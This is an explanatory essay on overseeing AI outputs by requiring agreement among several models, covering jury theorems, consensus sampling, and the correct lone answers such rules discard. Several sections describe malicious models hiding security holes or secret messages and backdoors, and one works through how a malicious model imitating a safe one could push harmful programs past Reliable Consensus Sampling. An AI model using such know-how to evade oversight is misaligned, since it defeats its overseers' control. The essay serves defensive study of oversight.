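# What oversight should do with correct outputs that only one model can produce

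## Why a correct answer can fail an agreement test

Some AI safety methods give several models the same question and release an answer only if enough of the models agree on it. The idea comes from voting and from engineering, where spare parts can keep a system running after one part fails. But when one model is stronger than the rest, it will sometimes find a correct answer that the others cannot, and the agreement test then rejects that answer.

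A clear example comes from *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 test in which four AI systems attempted ten unpublished research problems in mathematics and expert referees graded their proofs. Problem 5 asked the systems to prove or disprove that an equation for a quantity spreading through space under random noise has at most one invariant measure, which is roughly a long-run statistical equilibrium. ProofCouncil, a program that calls commercial models many times and was built by a mostly Swiss and Danish academic team, produced a proof that all three referees rated essentially flawless. Its argument differed from the one in the human proof.

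The other three systems failed. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) system listed conditions that would imply the result but did not show that the equation meets any of them, and it flagged this gap. Princeton's system, Momus, also submitted a solution marked as partial. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its proof as complete, but the proof treated a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. A non-expert would have had trouble finding this mistake.

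Suppose someone had used these four systems as a safety filter that releases a proof only if at least two of them can produce it. The filter would have released no proof for Problem 5.

The overseer is the person, organisation or program that decides whether anyone can use an AI output. An agreement rule is a filter that releases an output only if enough models give it, or would give it with similar probability. A lone answer is an output, right or wrong, that only one model in the group produces. Abstention means the system returns no output. A checker is any procedure that tests an output without having to produce it. Proof checkers, test suites, experiments and human reviewers are all checkers, as were the First Proof referees.

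The simplest agreement rule counts matching answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines this rule for a group of five models, which answers when at least t of them give the same answer and abstains otherwise. This is a majority vote when t = 3, while at t = 5 the models must all agree.

Abstaining is often sensible. First Proof (2026), the foundation that runs the mathematics test, introduced negative scores in its October 2026 round so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and scored zero on each. But Siege abstained only for itself, whereas an agreement rule abstains for the whole group, including any member that has the right answer.

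### How lone answers arise

For seven of the ten problems in the June round, at least one system earned a passing grade. On two of the seven, only ProofCouncil passed. ProofCouncil, the UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all ran mainly on the same OpenAI model, so a stronger model does not explain those two results. The software around the model made a difference, and luck may have too. Spending alone does not explain the results either, since on Problem 5 ProofCouncil cost $313 and the UCLA system cost $642.

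By October the spread was wider. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists nine correct solutions for ProofCouncil, seven for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Siege and none for Humanize. The list of entrants on First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page shows that ProofCouncil and MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra, while Humanize used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Each of the ten problems had at least one correct solution, but a unanimity rule would have released none of these solutions because Humanize didn't solve any of the problems.

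A majority rule would have done better, but the number of correct solutions limits how much. The scores add up to 23 correct solutions. If each of the ten problems had at least one solver, at most six could have had three or more. A three-of-five rule would therefore have lost a correct proof on at least four problems, regardless of how it determined whether two proofs were the same.

On harder problems, the best model may be the only one that finds any answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AIs on 68 mathematical problems that were open as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Solutions had to be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, or about two, and the other models solved none. A rule requiring a second model to find the proof would have discarded every correct answer.

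### Why overseers use agreement at all

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, set out its premises. A group with an odd number of members votes between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of voting correctly, p is greater than 1/2, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows, and it approaches certainty. For n voters that probability is

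$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If three voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, or 83.7% with five such voters.

The same arithmetic gives a reason to distrust lone answers. One of the three voters disagrees with the other two in 63% of votes. The lone voter is wrong and the pair right in 44.1% of all votes, while the lone voter is right and the pair wrong in 18.9%. A lone voter is therefore right only 30% of the time, and an overseer who knows nothing else should side with the pair. If a more cautious overseer required unanimity, the group would answer 37% of the questions and get nearly 93% of those right, but abstain on the rest.

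All of this depends on p being above 1/2 on the question being asked. If each of the three voters has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority is right 21.6% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. A voter who disagrees with the other two is then right 70% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this is a real difficulty for the theorem. A juror may be right more often than not across court cases and still be wrong nearly every time when the evidence is misleading, as when an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on camera.

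They also find that the two premises, competence and independence, are hard to justify together. Across cases, jurors may well be competent, but they are not independent, because they all see the same misleading evidence. If the case and its evidence are held fixed, independence becomes plausible but competence no longer is. Dietrich and Spiekermann keep a weaker conclusion, that larger groups are more reliable but even huge ones remain fallible. This conclusion requires that voters face easy problems at least as often as correspondingly difficult ones.

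Groups of AI models violate the premises in two further ways, because the models differ in ability and tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

### Honest error and malice

The jury theorem covers honest error, where every voter tries to find the right answer and some fail. Overseers may also want an agreement rule to limit a model that is trying to do harm.

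Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) address this second job in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. They worry about a model that writes working code with a deliberate security hole, or that hides a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or text. Earlier mathematical results show that such additions can be impossible to detect by inspecting the output, even for a very capable inspector. Kalai and colleagues therefore check whether other models could have produced the same output. If a second model would have given it with about the same probability, a malicious first model had little opportunity to add anything of its own. Their method, consensus sampling, deliberately discards lone answers, a loss they accept because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one".

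To reduce honest error, a group needs members that are good at the task, but to limit malice it needs enough members that are safe, and a safe model can be quite bad at mathematics. Adding several weak but trustworthy models may make it harder for a malicious member to get its output through while making the group's answers worse.

A remedy for honest error can be useless against malice, or can make it more dangerous. One such remedy is to give more competent voters more weight. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that the most accurate voting rule does this when voters are independent. If one model is far more competent than the others, its vote may decide every question. This improves accuracy, but if that model is malicious, the overseer has given it control of the output.

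Another remedy is to sample one model many times and keep its most frequent answer. This can remove occasional reasoning errors, but it doesn't protect against a model that inserts the same security hole every time, because all the answers come from that model.

A test suite can show that a program that only one model produced returns the right results on the tested inputs. This is good evidence that the model didn't make a mistake, but much weaker evidence that the program does nothing else. An overseer who requires agreement only to catch mistakes could therefore reasonably drop the requirement once a reliable checker is available, while one who uses it to contain a malicious model would still need it.

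### What a lone answer may be

Some answers that only one model gives are wrong. Problem 1 in the June test was to determine whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. Three systems correctly answered yes, and their proofs passed. Only Momus answered no, and it tried to prove that no such structure exists. An agreement rule would have correctly rejected that answer.

Others are correct and harmless, as ProofCouncil's proof on Problem 5 appears to be.

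A lone answer can also be correct on the property tested but harmful in some other way. Kalai and colleagues give an example from cryptography, with human designers in place of AI. The US standards agency NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and it came out years later that the National Security Agency had built a backdoor into it. The generator's numbers could pass for random, but anyone who held the key to the backdoor could predict them.

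An overseer who uses an agreement rule cannot tell whether a lone answer is wrong, harmful, or both correct and harmless, because the rule shows only that no other model gave it. Discarding every lone answer removes the wrong and harmful ones, but also all the correct and harmless ones.

A checker can separate some of the cases. The First Proof referees easily told Momus's attempt on Problem 1 from ProofCouncil's success on Problem 5. But they were reading for mathematical correctness, and none of them could have ruled out a message encoded in ProofCouncil's choice of words. That possibility probably matters little for a proof that mathematicians will read and rewrite, but hidden content is a much more serious concern in a long program that will run on a company's servers.

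### Short answers and long outputs

Whether an answer counts as unique also depends on what the overseer compares. Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, but proofs and programs are harder because there are many ways to write a correct one.

On Problem 7 in the June test, all four systems correctly showed that a statement was false, using slightly different counterexamples. Problem 9 asked for a way to read certain numbers as counts of combinatorial objects. Three systems answered correctly, each counting different objects. A rule requiring matching text would have treated these as three lone answers and released none of them. A rule requiring matching meaning would have needed someone to show that the three descriptions always give the same numbers, which is itself a mathematical problem.

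Comparing probabilities avoids the need for identical text, but small differences in style add up. Suppose two models write equally good proofs, each with a hundred independent choices between two acceptable wordings. At each choice, one model picks the first wording 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. The two models' probabilities overlap by 80% on a single choice, but by only about 4% over the whole text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may be tiny for long outputs from existing language models, even when every model is benign.

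An overseer could ask for agreement on the conclusion alone. All four write-ups on Problem 5 argued for the same correct conclusion, that there is at most one invariant measure. A vote on that question would have released a correct "yes", although ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's vote would have rested on a faulty argument. The proof would still have been a lone answer. Agreement that a theorem is true is no evidence that a particular twelve-page proof of it is sound, or that the text contains nothing besides the proof. Software raises the same difficulty, because several models may agree on what a program should do when only one can write it.

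## Consensus sampling, a rule that discards lone answers by design

Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, relies on calculating the probability that a language model would write a given text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in a text gives the probability of the whole text. Software can do this for any text, including one that a different model wrote.

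The idea came from work by Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), who tried to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, they split the data in two, trained one model on each half, and gave every output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. If a protected work appears in only one half, only one model can have memorised it. The other model gives it almost no probability, so the combined model does too.

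They tested a version of this filter on small pictures, after adding many copies of two images to the training data. It rejected 3.5% of the unfiltered model's outputs, and none of 2,000 pictures that passed was a copy of either image. Discarding lone outputs worked well there because the lone outputs were the copies. Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to models that may be malicious, but in that setting a lone output could also be a good answer.

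### The algorithm

The overseer has k models and chooses two numbers. The number s is how many of the models the overseer is willing to assume are safe, without knowing which ones. The number R is the maximum number of rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
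3. Divide the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all k, and release y with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If y is not released, start again with a new draw. After R failed rounds, abstain.

Writing $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$ for the sorted probabilities, the ratio in step 3 is

$$a(y) = \frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}.$$

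Suppose k = 3 and s = 2, and the models assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to an answer. The mean of the two smallest is 0.35 and the mean of all three is 0.4, so each time this answer comes up, the algorithm releases it with probability 0.35/0.4, or 87.5%.

Suppose one strong model gives the correct answer with probability 0.9, and the other two each give it with probability one in a million. The algorithm picks the strong model a third of the time, so the answer comes up in 30% of rounds. But the mean of the two smallest probabilities is one in a million, so the algorithm accepts the answer only about once in every 300,000 times it comes up. The algorithm therefore releases the answer with probability one in a million in each round, and about one in 100,000 over ten rounds.

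The strong model's confidence makes no difference. The chance of drawing y in step 1 is the mean of all k probabilities, which is also the denominator in step 3, so the two cancel. The probability that a round releases y is therefore just the mean of the s smallest probabilities:

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y).$$

If the strong model had given the answer probability 0.1 or 0.99 instead of 0.9, the result would have been the same.

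Consensus sampling limits what one model can do alone, but it doesn't protect against an error that most of the group shares, so it may also release something worse in place of the lone answer. Suppose the two weaker models share a misconception and each gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.6, while the strong model never gives it. The two smallest probabilities are then 0 and 0.6, so each round releases the wrong answer with probability 0.3. The chance of releasing it within ten rounds is about 97%.

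### The guarantee

Let U be any set of unsafe outputs, and call the probability that a model produces something in U its risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of consensus sampling is at most R times the mean risk of the s safest models:

$$q(U) \le \frac{R}{s}\,\bigl(p_{(1)}(U) + \dots + p_{(s)}(U)\bigr).$$

Here q(U) is the probability that the algorithm releases something in U, and $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the i-th smallest risk among the k models.

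The proof starts with a single round, which releases y with probability g(y), so R rounds release it with probability at most R × g(y). The total risk is therefore at most R times the sum of g(y) over every output in U. For each output, g(y) is the mean of the s smallest probabilities, so it cannot be larger than the mean over any group of s models, including the s models that are safest with respect to U. Summing those means over U shows that the total risk is at most R times the average risk of those s models.

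For example, suppose each safe model inserts a particular kind of security hole into a program one time in a billion. With R = 1,000, the algorithm releases such a program at most one time in a million, even if every other model inserts the hole every time. The overseer does not have to detect the hole or know what kind to look for, because the bound holds for every possible U.

The guarantee is useful only when safe models almost never produce the harm. Kalai and colleagues give the example of models that a user can jailbreak, meaning trick into ignoring their safety training, perhaps 5% of the time. Multiplying 5% by an R of 10 gives a bound of 50%, which is too high to be much use. Some jailbreak prompts also work on many models at once. The method works better against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular prompt sets off, because an attacker would have to plant the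 same one in more than k − s of the models.

The same reasoning limits secret messages. A malicious model might choose its words so that an accomplice can decode something from them. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information per prompt to what the safe models' outputs already contain. They prove this by describing an equivalent procedure that draws R outputs in advance from the safe models alone. The remaining models affect only which of these outputs the procedure returns, or whether it abstains. There are R + 1 options, so log₂(R + 1) bits are enough to record the choice.

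At R = 15 the limit is 4 bits per prompt, so passing on a 256-bit encryption key would take at least 64 prompts. Kalai and colleagues warn that leaks can accumulate over repeated use.

The leakage limit also explains why the rule blocks the lone answer. If the safe models would give an answer only one time in a million, reliably releasing it conveys about 20 bits that those models did not supply. The limit is the same whether those bits are a mathematical insight or part of a stolen password.

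### Why the loss is inherent

Kalai and colleagues accept the loss of correct lone answers because the one brilliant model may be malicious. Two cases with the same numbers show why they cannot avoid this loss.

In the first case, all three models are honest. The strong model has found a correct proof and gives it probability 0.9, while the two weaker models each give it one in a million. In the second case, the strong model is malicious and gives probability 0.9 to a program with a hidden security hole. The two weaker models are safe and each give the program one in a million. A rule that uses only these probabilities has the same inputs in both cases, so it has to release the text equally often. To keep the guarantee in the malicious case, it can release the program with probability at most R in a million, so the same limit applies to the correct proof.

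Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule using the same probabilities can release more answers than consensus sampling at the same risk. They measure a rule by its worst-case factor, the largest ratio between the probability that the rule releases some output and the mean probability that some group of s models gives it. A low factor means a strong guarantee.

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which is the probability that a single round releases anything. Among rules that never abstain, the lowest possible worst-case factor is 1/Z, and the only rule that achieves it releases each output with probability g(y)/Z. Any other rule that never abstains also has probabilities that add up to 1, so it must release at least one output with probability above g(y)/Z. The s models that give this output the lowest probabilities give it a mean probability of g(y), so the factor for that group is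 above 1/Z.

Abstaining scales the factor down in proportion, so a rule that answers half as often, with the same distribution of answers when it does answer, has half the factor. Consensus sampling with any R is a scaled-down version of the best rule that never abstains. No other rule can match both its abstention rate and its worst-case factor.

The theorem assumes that the overseer knows nothing about which s models are safe, and that any output might be the harmful one. An overseer with more information can do better. Suppose it knew that the two safe models were the strong model and one of the weaker ones. Their mean probability for the lone answer is about 0.45, so releasing it 45% of the time would add no risk beyond theirs. A checker also provides new information, because it can rule out some ways an output could be bad. The overseer could also change the probabilities, for instance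 by giving the weaker models hints. But no further calculation on the original probabilities will allow the overseer to release a lone answer without weakening the guarantee.

### How often the algorithm abstains

Each round releases something with probability Z, and the rounds are independent, so the algorithm abstains with probability

$$P(\text{abstain}) = (1-Z)^R.$$

If Z is 0.05, the algorithm abstains 60% of the time with ten rounds and 0.6% of the time with a hundred. Raising R therefore makes answers more likely, but it weakens the guarantee and takes more computation.

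Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models and s = 2, a malicious third model cannot push Z below half the overlap between the two safe ones, because the second smallest of the three probabilities for any output is at least as large as the smaller of the two safe ones. If the safe models overlap by 20%, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for fifty.

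Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version for any group in which more than half the models are safe. It replaces the 20% with the largest overlap among any k − s + 1 of the safe models, then divides by s. Without a safe majority, this protection can fail. At s = 1, the safety guarantee holds with just one safe model, but a malicious model can force the algorithm to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the others would write.

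### How much language models overlap

Low overlap on long texts is the main practical obstacle to consensus sampling. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, overlaps with itself when run on two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. The weights were identical, but small numerical differences between the programs changed the probabilities. For texts of 500 tokens, the overlap was only 41%.

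Part of the difference came from a setting that limited each program to the 20 most likely next tokens, so a token near the cut-off could be possible in one program and impossible in the other. Changing how many of the same texts the programs scored at once raised the estimated overlap to between 58% and 64%. Price and colleagues also found that the programs' built-in functions for scoring a text did not reproduce the probabilities the programs used to write it. An overseer running consensus sampling would need to deal with this, since the guarantee assumes exact probabilities.

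An overlap of 41% is still workable. If two safe models out of three overlapped that much, consensus sampling with ten rounds would abstain at most about 10% of the time. But the 41% comes from comparing one model with itself, and different models overlap less.

Vyas and colleagues compared pairs of language models trained in the same way on separate parts of a large collection of web text. Their copyright bound for a single token averaged 0.508 bits for models with 125 million parameters and 0.228 bits for models with 350 million. These figures correspond to overlaps of very roughly 70% and 85% on each token. If a combined model applied the rule token by token, 0.228 bits per token would add up to about 23 bits over 100 tokens, or a factor of about seven million.

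The overlap between whole texts can be much larger than this multiplication suggests. In the earlier example of two models that choose between pairs of wordings, the overlap was 80% per choice and about 4% over a hundred choices. Multiplying 0.8 by itself a hundred times gives one in five billion. Small differences can cancel out over a long text, because each model sometimes makes the choices that the other prefers.

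Models from different developers are probably even further apart. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares 1,018 models on 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes, about the length of a long paragraph. It measures distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely a text is under the model that wrote it than under the other model. One adapted version of Meta's Llama 3 8B was about 7 units from the original, which corresponds to a text being roughly a thousand times more likely under the model that wrote it. DeepSeek's 7B base model was 245 units from its own chat version, which corresponds to a factor with more than a hundred digits, and 914 units from a Mistral model.

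These figures do not measure overlap directly. The texts came from an existing collection, not from the models, and the distances rest on an approximation that assumes every model fits those texts well. A few texts to which one model assigns very low probability can also dominate an average. None of the texts answered a prompt, and a shared prompt would narrow the possible outputs. Still, the differences are so large that substantial overlap on long free-form text seems unlikely.

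They also point to a tradeoff in choosing the models. Closely related models overlap the most, but a backdoor in their common ancestor may be present in all of them. Kalai and colleagues recommend models from separate developers, which are more likely to fail independently but overlap less.

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for optimism about overlap between models. A good model adapts to the text so far, so it may continue a punctuation style it would not usually choose, and small differences then stop multiplying. Overlap is also much easier for short answers, such as a chemical formula or a yes-or-no decision. Neither reason helps much with a long proof that only one model can find. The weaker models give it a low probability because they cannot produce the mathematics, and a shared style would not change that.

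When a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of its final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many to add up. Vyas and colleagues had the same problem with their image models, which produce a picture through a long series of random steps, so they compared the probabilities of the whole series instead. This keeps the guarantee, but two models that reach the same answer by different routes may then appear to disagree.

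### Buying fewer abstentions with more risk

Kalai and colleagues also describe a looser version of the algorithm, with a slack parameter L. It multiplies the acceptance ratio by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1:

$$a_L(y) = \min\{1,\; 2^L a(y)\}.$$

The risk bound also grows by a factor of 2^L, and the leakage limit grows by L bits. An overseer could get the same bound by running 2^L times as many rounds, but adding slack is much faster.

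Suppose one model gives the lone answer a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it one in a million each. Setting L = 10 raises the chance of release to about 0.1% per round. At L = 19, the algorithm accepts the answer whenever it comes up, which is in 30% of rounds. With ten rounds, the guarantee then allows about five million times the safe models' risk. If their risk is one in a billion, the bound is 0.5%, which some overseers might accept. If it is one in a million, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

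The argument for slack is that the bound describes the worst case, and an attacker who does not know the safe models' probabilities may be unable to exploit all of the slack. Kalai and colleagues compare this to differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data, which often works in practice at settings where its formal guarantee is weak.

Slack worked well in the picture experiment by Vyas and colleagues. They accepted any picture whose probability under the unfiltered model was at most 2^500 times its probability under each of the two half-trained models. They estimated that a safe model would reproduce a given picture exactly with a probability of around 2^−7680, so even after multiplying by 2^500, the bound was below 2^−7000. The threshold also clearly separated the ordinary pictures from the copied ones.

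Slack works when the safe models are much less likely to produce the unwanted outputs than the wanted ones, as they were with the copies. There may be no threshold that separates a correct lone answer from unwanted outputs. If the weaker models would write a brilliant proof one time in a million, and a program with a hidden vulnerability just as often, any amount of slack that admits the proof also admits the program.

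### A version that never abstains

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider frequent abstention a serious defect because users who ask for a medical diagnosis or code need an answer. They propose Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns one.

It begins with the same R rounds as consensus sampling, but it keeps a record of every rejected output and its acceptance ratio. If all R rounds fail, it enters a last phase:

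1. Keep the s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance ratios, or all R of them if R is smaller than s.
2. For each one, add up the largest k − s of the probabilities that the models gave it.
3. Return the output with the highest total.

The last phase uses the highest probabilities because a malicious model can sabotage a good output by giving it a very low one. Ignoring the low values prevents this, but it also lets a malicious model raise the total for its own output by giving it a high probability. With three models and s = 2, the total is the single largest probability, so a lone answer can get through if one model gives it a high probability, whether the answer is correct or malicious.

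Cui and colleagues give the following bound on the risk, where ρ(U) is the probability that the last phase returns something unsafe:

$$q(U) \le R \cdot \mu(U) + (1-Z)^R \cdot \rho(U).$$

The first term is the original guarantee, where μ(U) is the safe models' mean risk. Cui and colleagues treat the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows, which is true if Z stays well above zero. But if Z is one in a million and R is 17, then (1 − Z)^R is about 0.99998, and the bound is little better than ρ(U). The algorithm needs its last phase precisely when overlap is low.

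The optimality theorem leads to the same conclusion. A rule that never abstains has a worst-case factor of at least 1/Z, so if Z is one in a million, the factor is at least a million, whatever happens in the last phase.

An attack on a group of three models, with three rounds and s = 2, shows how this could go wrong. The two safe models, A and B, write so differently that their outputs hardly overlap, and each produces a certain kind of harmful program one time in a billion. The malicious model imitates A but writes only the harmful programs. Nearly every round fails. A harmful program has an acceptance ratio of around one in a billion, because A could conceivably have written it. If the outputs of A and B overlap little enough, a harmless program from either has an even lower ratio. The last phase keeps two outputs, and both are harmful whenever at least two of the three draws come from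 the malicious model, which happens 26% of the time. Ordinary consensus sampling would release a harmful program at most three times in a billion.

Cui and colleagues tested both algorithms in simulation, averaging results across 8,000 runs. They took the safe models' probabilities from three Qwen models responding to two collections of harmful requests, and altered these to make the unsafe models' probabilities. Their "safe rate" is the share of runs that end with an output from a safe model, so abstentions lower consensus sampling's rate. The table lists abstentions separately and shows the remainder as the share of outputs from unsafe models.

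| Setting | Algorithm | Output from a safe model | Output from an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
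| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling released far more outputs from safe models than consensus sampling did, and its advantage was largest when the unsafe models colluded. In that setting, more than 90% of the outputs that consensus sampling released came from unsafe models. But Reliable Consensus Sampling also released more outputs from unsafe models in all three settings, about twice as many on average.

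Consensus sampling abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, and Reliable Consensus Sampling enters its last phase with the same probability. In these simulations, that probability was between 72% and 83% (see the abstention column), so the term that the bound's proof treats as negligible applied to most runs.

The safe rate is also an imperfect measure of safety, because it records which model wrote an output, not whether the output was harmful. Consensus sampling permits a malicious model's output when safe models would have been about as likely to write it, and such an output is usually harmless. If every model in a group behaved identically, half of the outputs could come from models labelled unsafe without any added danger.

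Cui and colleagues offer two modifications. One flips a coin after R failed rounds to decide between abstaining and entering the last phase, which halves the added risk but brings back half of the abstentions. The other excludes a model from similar tasks if it gave the highest probability to a released output that someone later judged unsafe. In their simulations, about 90% of the models this procedure singled out were unsafe. The judgment adds information that the probabilities alone do not contain, but it comes only after a harmful output has been released.

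## How many correct answers an agreement rule loses

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question independently. Two of them are right 60% of the time and the third is right 90% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324. The strong model and exactly one weak model are right with probability 0.432, and only the two weak models are right with probability 0.036. The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, so an overseer would do better to use the strong model alone.

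The correct answers that a majority vote loses come from cases in which the weak models agree and outvote the strong one, which happens 18% of the time. The strong model is right in 80% of those cases. A weak model outvoted by the other two is right only 10% of the time.

Real groups show a similar loss. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. The majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member on a hard multiple-choice test, and 2 points below on an easier mix of tests.

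### Giving stronger models more weight

If the overseer knows how good each voter is, it can weight the votes. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) sets out the best weights for independent voters, which Nitzan and Paroush derived in 1982. Each vote counts in proportion to the log-odds that the voter is right:

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The weak models get a weight of 0.41 each and the strong model gets 2.20. The strong model now wins every disagreement, and the group is right 90% of the time. Six 60% models would have to agree to outvote it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that equal votes are best when voters are equally able.

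Agreement between weak models is stronger evidence when a question has more options. If there are K options and a model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight becomes ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With four options, the strong model still outvotes the pair, but its lone answer is right only about 55% of the time. With ten options, the pair should outvote the strong model, because two independent models would rarely pick the same wrong answer by chance.

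All of this assumes that the overseer knows each model's ability on the kind of question being asked, that the models err independently, and that they are honest. To learn a model's ability, the overseer needs similar questions with known answers, which are scarce for problems that nobody else has solved. A malicious model could also answer well for months to earn a high weight.

### Trust and yield

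An overseer that can abstain needs more than one measure of success, and *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses three. Accuracy is the share of all questions for which the group releases a correct answer. Trust is the share of released answers that are correct. Yield is the share of questions for which the group releases any answer. Accuracy therefore equals trust times yield.

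Oracle accuracy is the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. No rule that chooses among the models' answers can have a higher accuracy. The gap between oracle accuracy and a rule's accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one model was right but the rule did not release the correct answer.

For the three models above, oracle accuracy is 98.4%, and the rules compare as follows:

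| Rule | Accuracy | Trust | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Unanimity | 32.4% | 95.3% | 34.0% |

Requiring unanimity raises trust by about five points over the strong model alone, but it loses about two-thirds of the group's correct answers.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that raising the threshold never increases accuracy or yield. A threshold can even discard the most popular answer. Suppose 15% of votes go to the correct answer, 10% go to the most common wrong one, and the other 75% are spread over many other answers. In a large group, the correct answer will almost certainly get the most votes, but a rule that requires half the votes releases nothing.

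In their experiments, stricter thresholds raised trust, with losses in yield and accuracy that they describe as relatively modest. They asked 50 copies of Meta's Llama 3 70B to do multiplication without showing any working, and trust rose from 61% to 88% as the threshold increased. On arithmetic with several operations, it rose from 48% to 65%. When copies of a smaller Llama model extracted three facts about heart patients from 500 clinical reports, trust in the severity of one valve problem, mitral regurgitation, rose from 70% to 93%.

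The members of those groups were all copies of one model, so none was more capable than the others. An answer that only one copy gives is usually a mistake, so discarding such answers loses few correct ones. The experiments show that thresholds catch occasional errors, but do not measure how many correct answers are lost when one member can solve problems that the rest cannot.

### Unanimous juries

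Under a softer agreement rule, the other models only have to approve an answer, not produce it themselves. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this on SQL database queries. Six models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests, giving 492 candidates. Juries drawn from the same six models accepted a query only if every member judged it correct. To find out which queries were actually correct, Ullah and Serwadda ran each one on ten different databases and compared its results with those of a human-written query.

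Single judges varied widely. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of two or three did slightly better. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more of the correct ones, because each extra judge could veto a query.

If the judges had erred independently, the juries should have improved much faster. Three independent judges who each accept 95% of correct queries and 60% of wrong ones would unanimously accept 86% of the correct queries and only 22% of the wrong ones. The best juries of three in the experiment still accepted somewhat under 60% of the wrong queries, which suggests that their members often missed the same errors.

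Juries that included OpenAI's two open models, the strongest in the group, were often among the best of their size, while juries with weaker models tended to rank near the bottom. One of the weaker models, Code Llama, could barely tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones. All the requests concerned one online shop, and the strongest models could answer almost all of them, so the experiment offers little evidence about queries that only one model could write.

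### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 benchmark, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. On 300 of them (98.4%), at least one model was right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 276 (90.5%), and the majority vote on 257 (84.3%). The vote therefore lost the correct answer on 43 questions that at least one model got right.

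A unanimity rule would have lost far more. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, so it would have released correct answers to those and lost the other 205. In return, trust would have been at least 95%, because only five questions were missed by all 15 models, so at most five of the released answers could have been wrong.

The models tended to fail on the same questions, and those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models also differed greatly in ability, with the weakest right on only 57.7% of the questions, but this does not explain the vote's poor result. Fifteen independent models with the same accuracies would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

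According to the benchmark paper, the models collectively have the knowledge to answer, but "no unsupervised aggregation rule recovers it". The paper tested an equal vote, which doesn't support a conclusion about every such rule. Giving the stronger models more weight might have recovered some of the lost answers.

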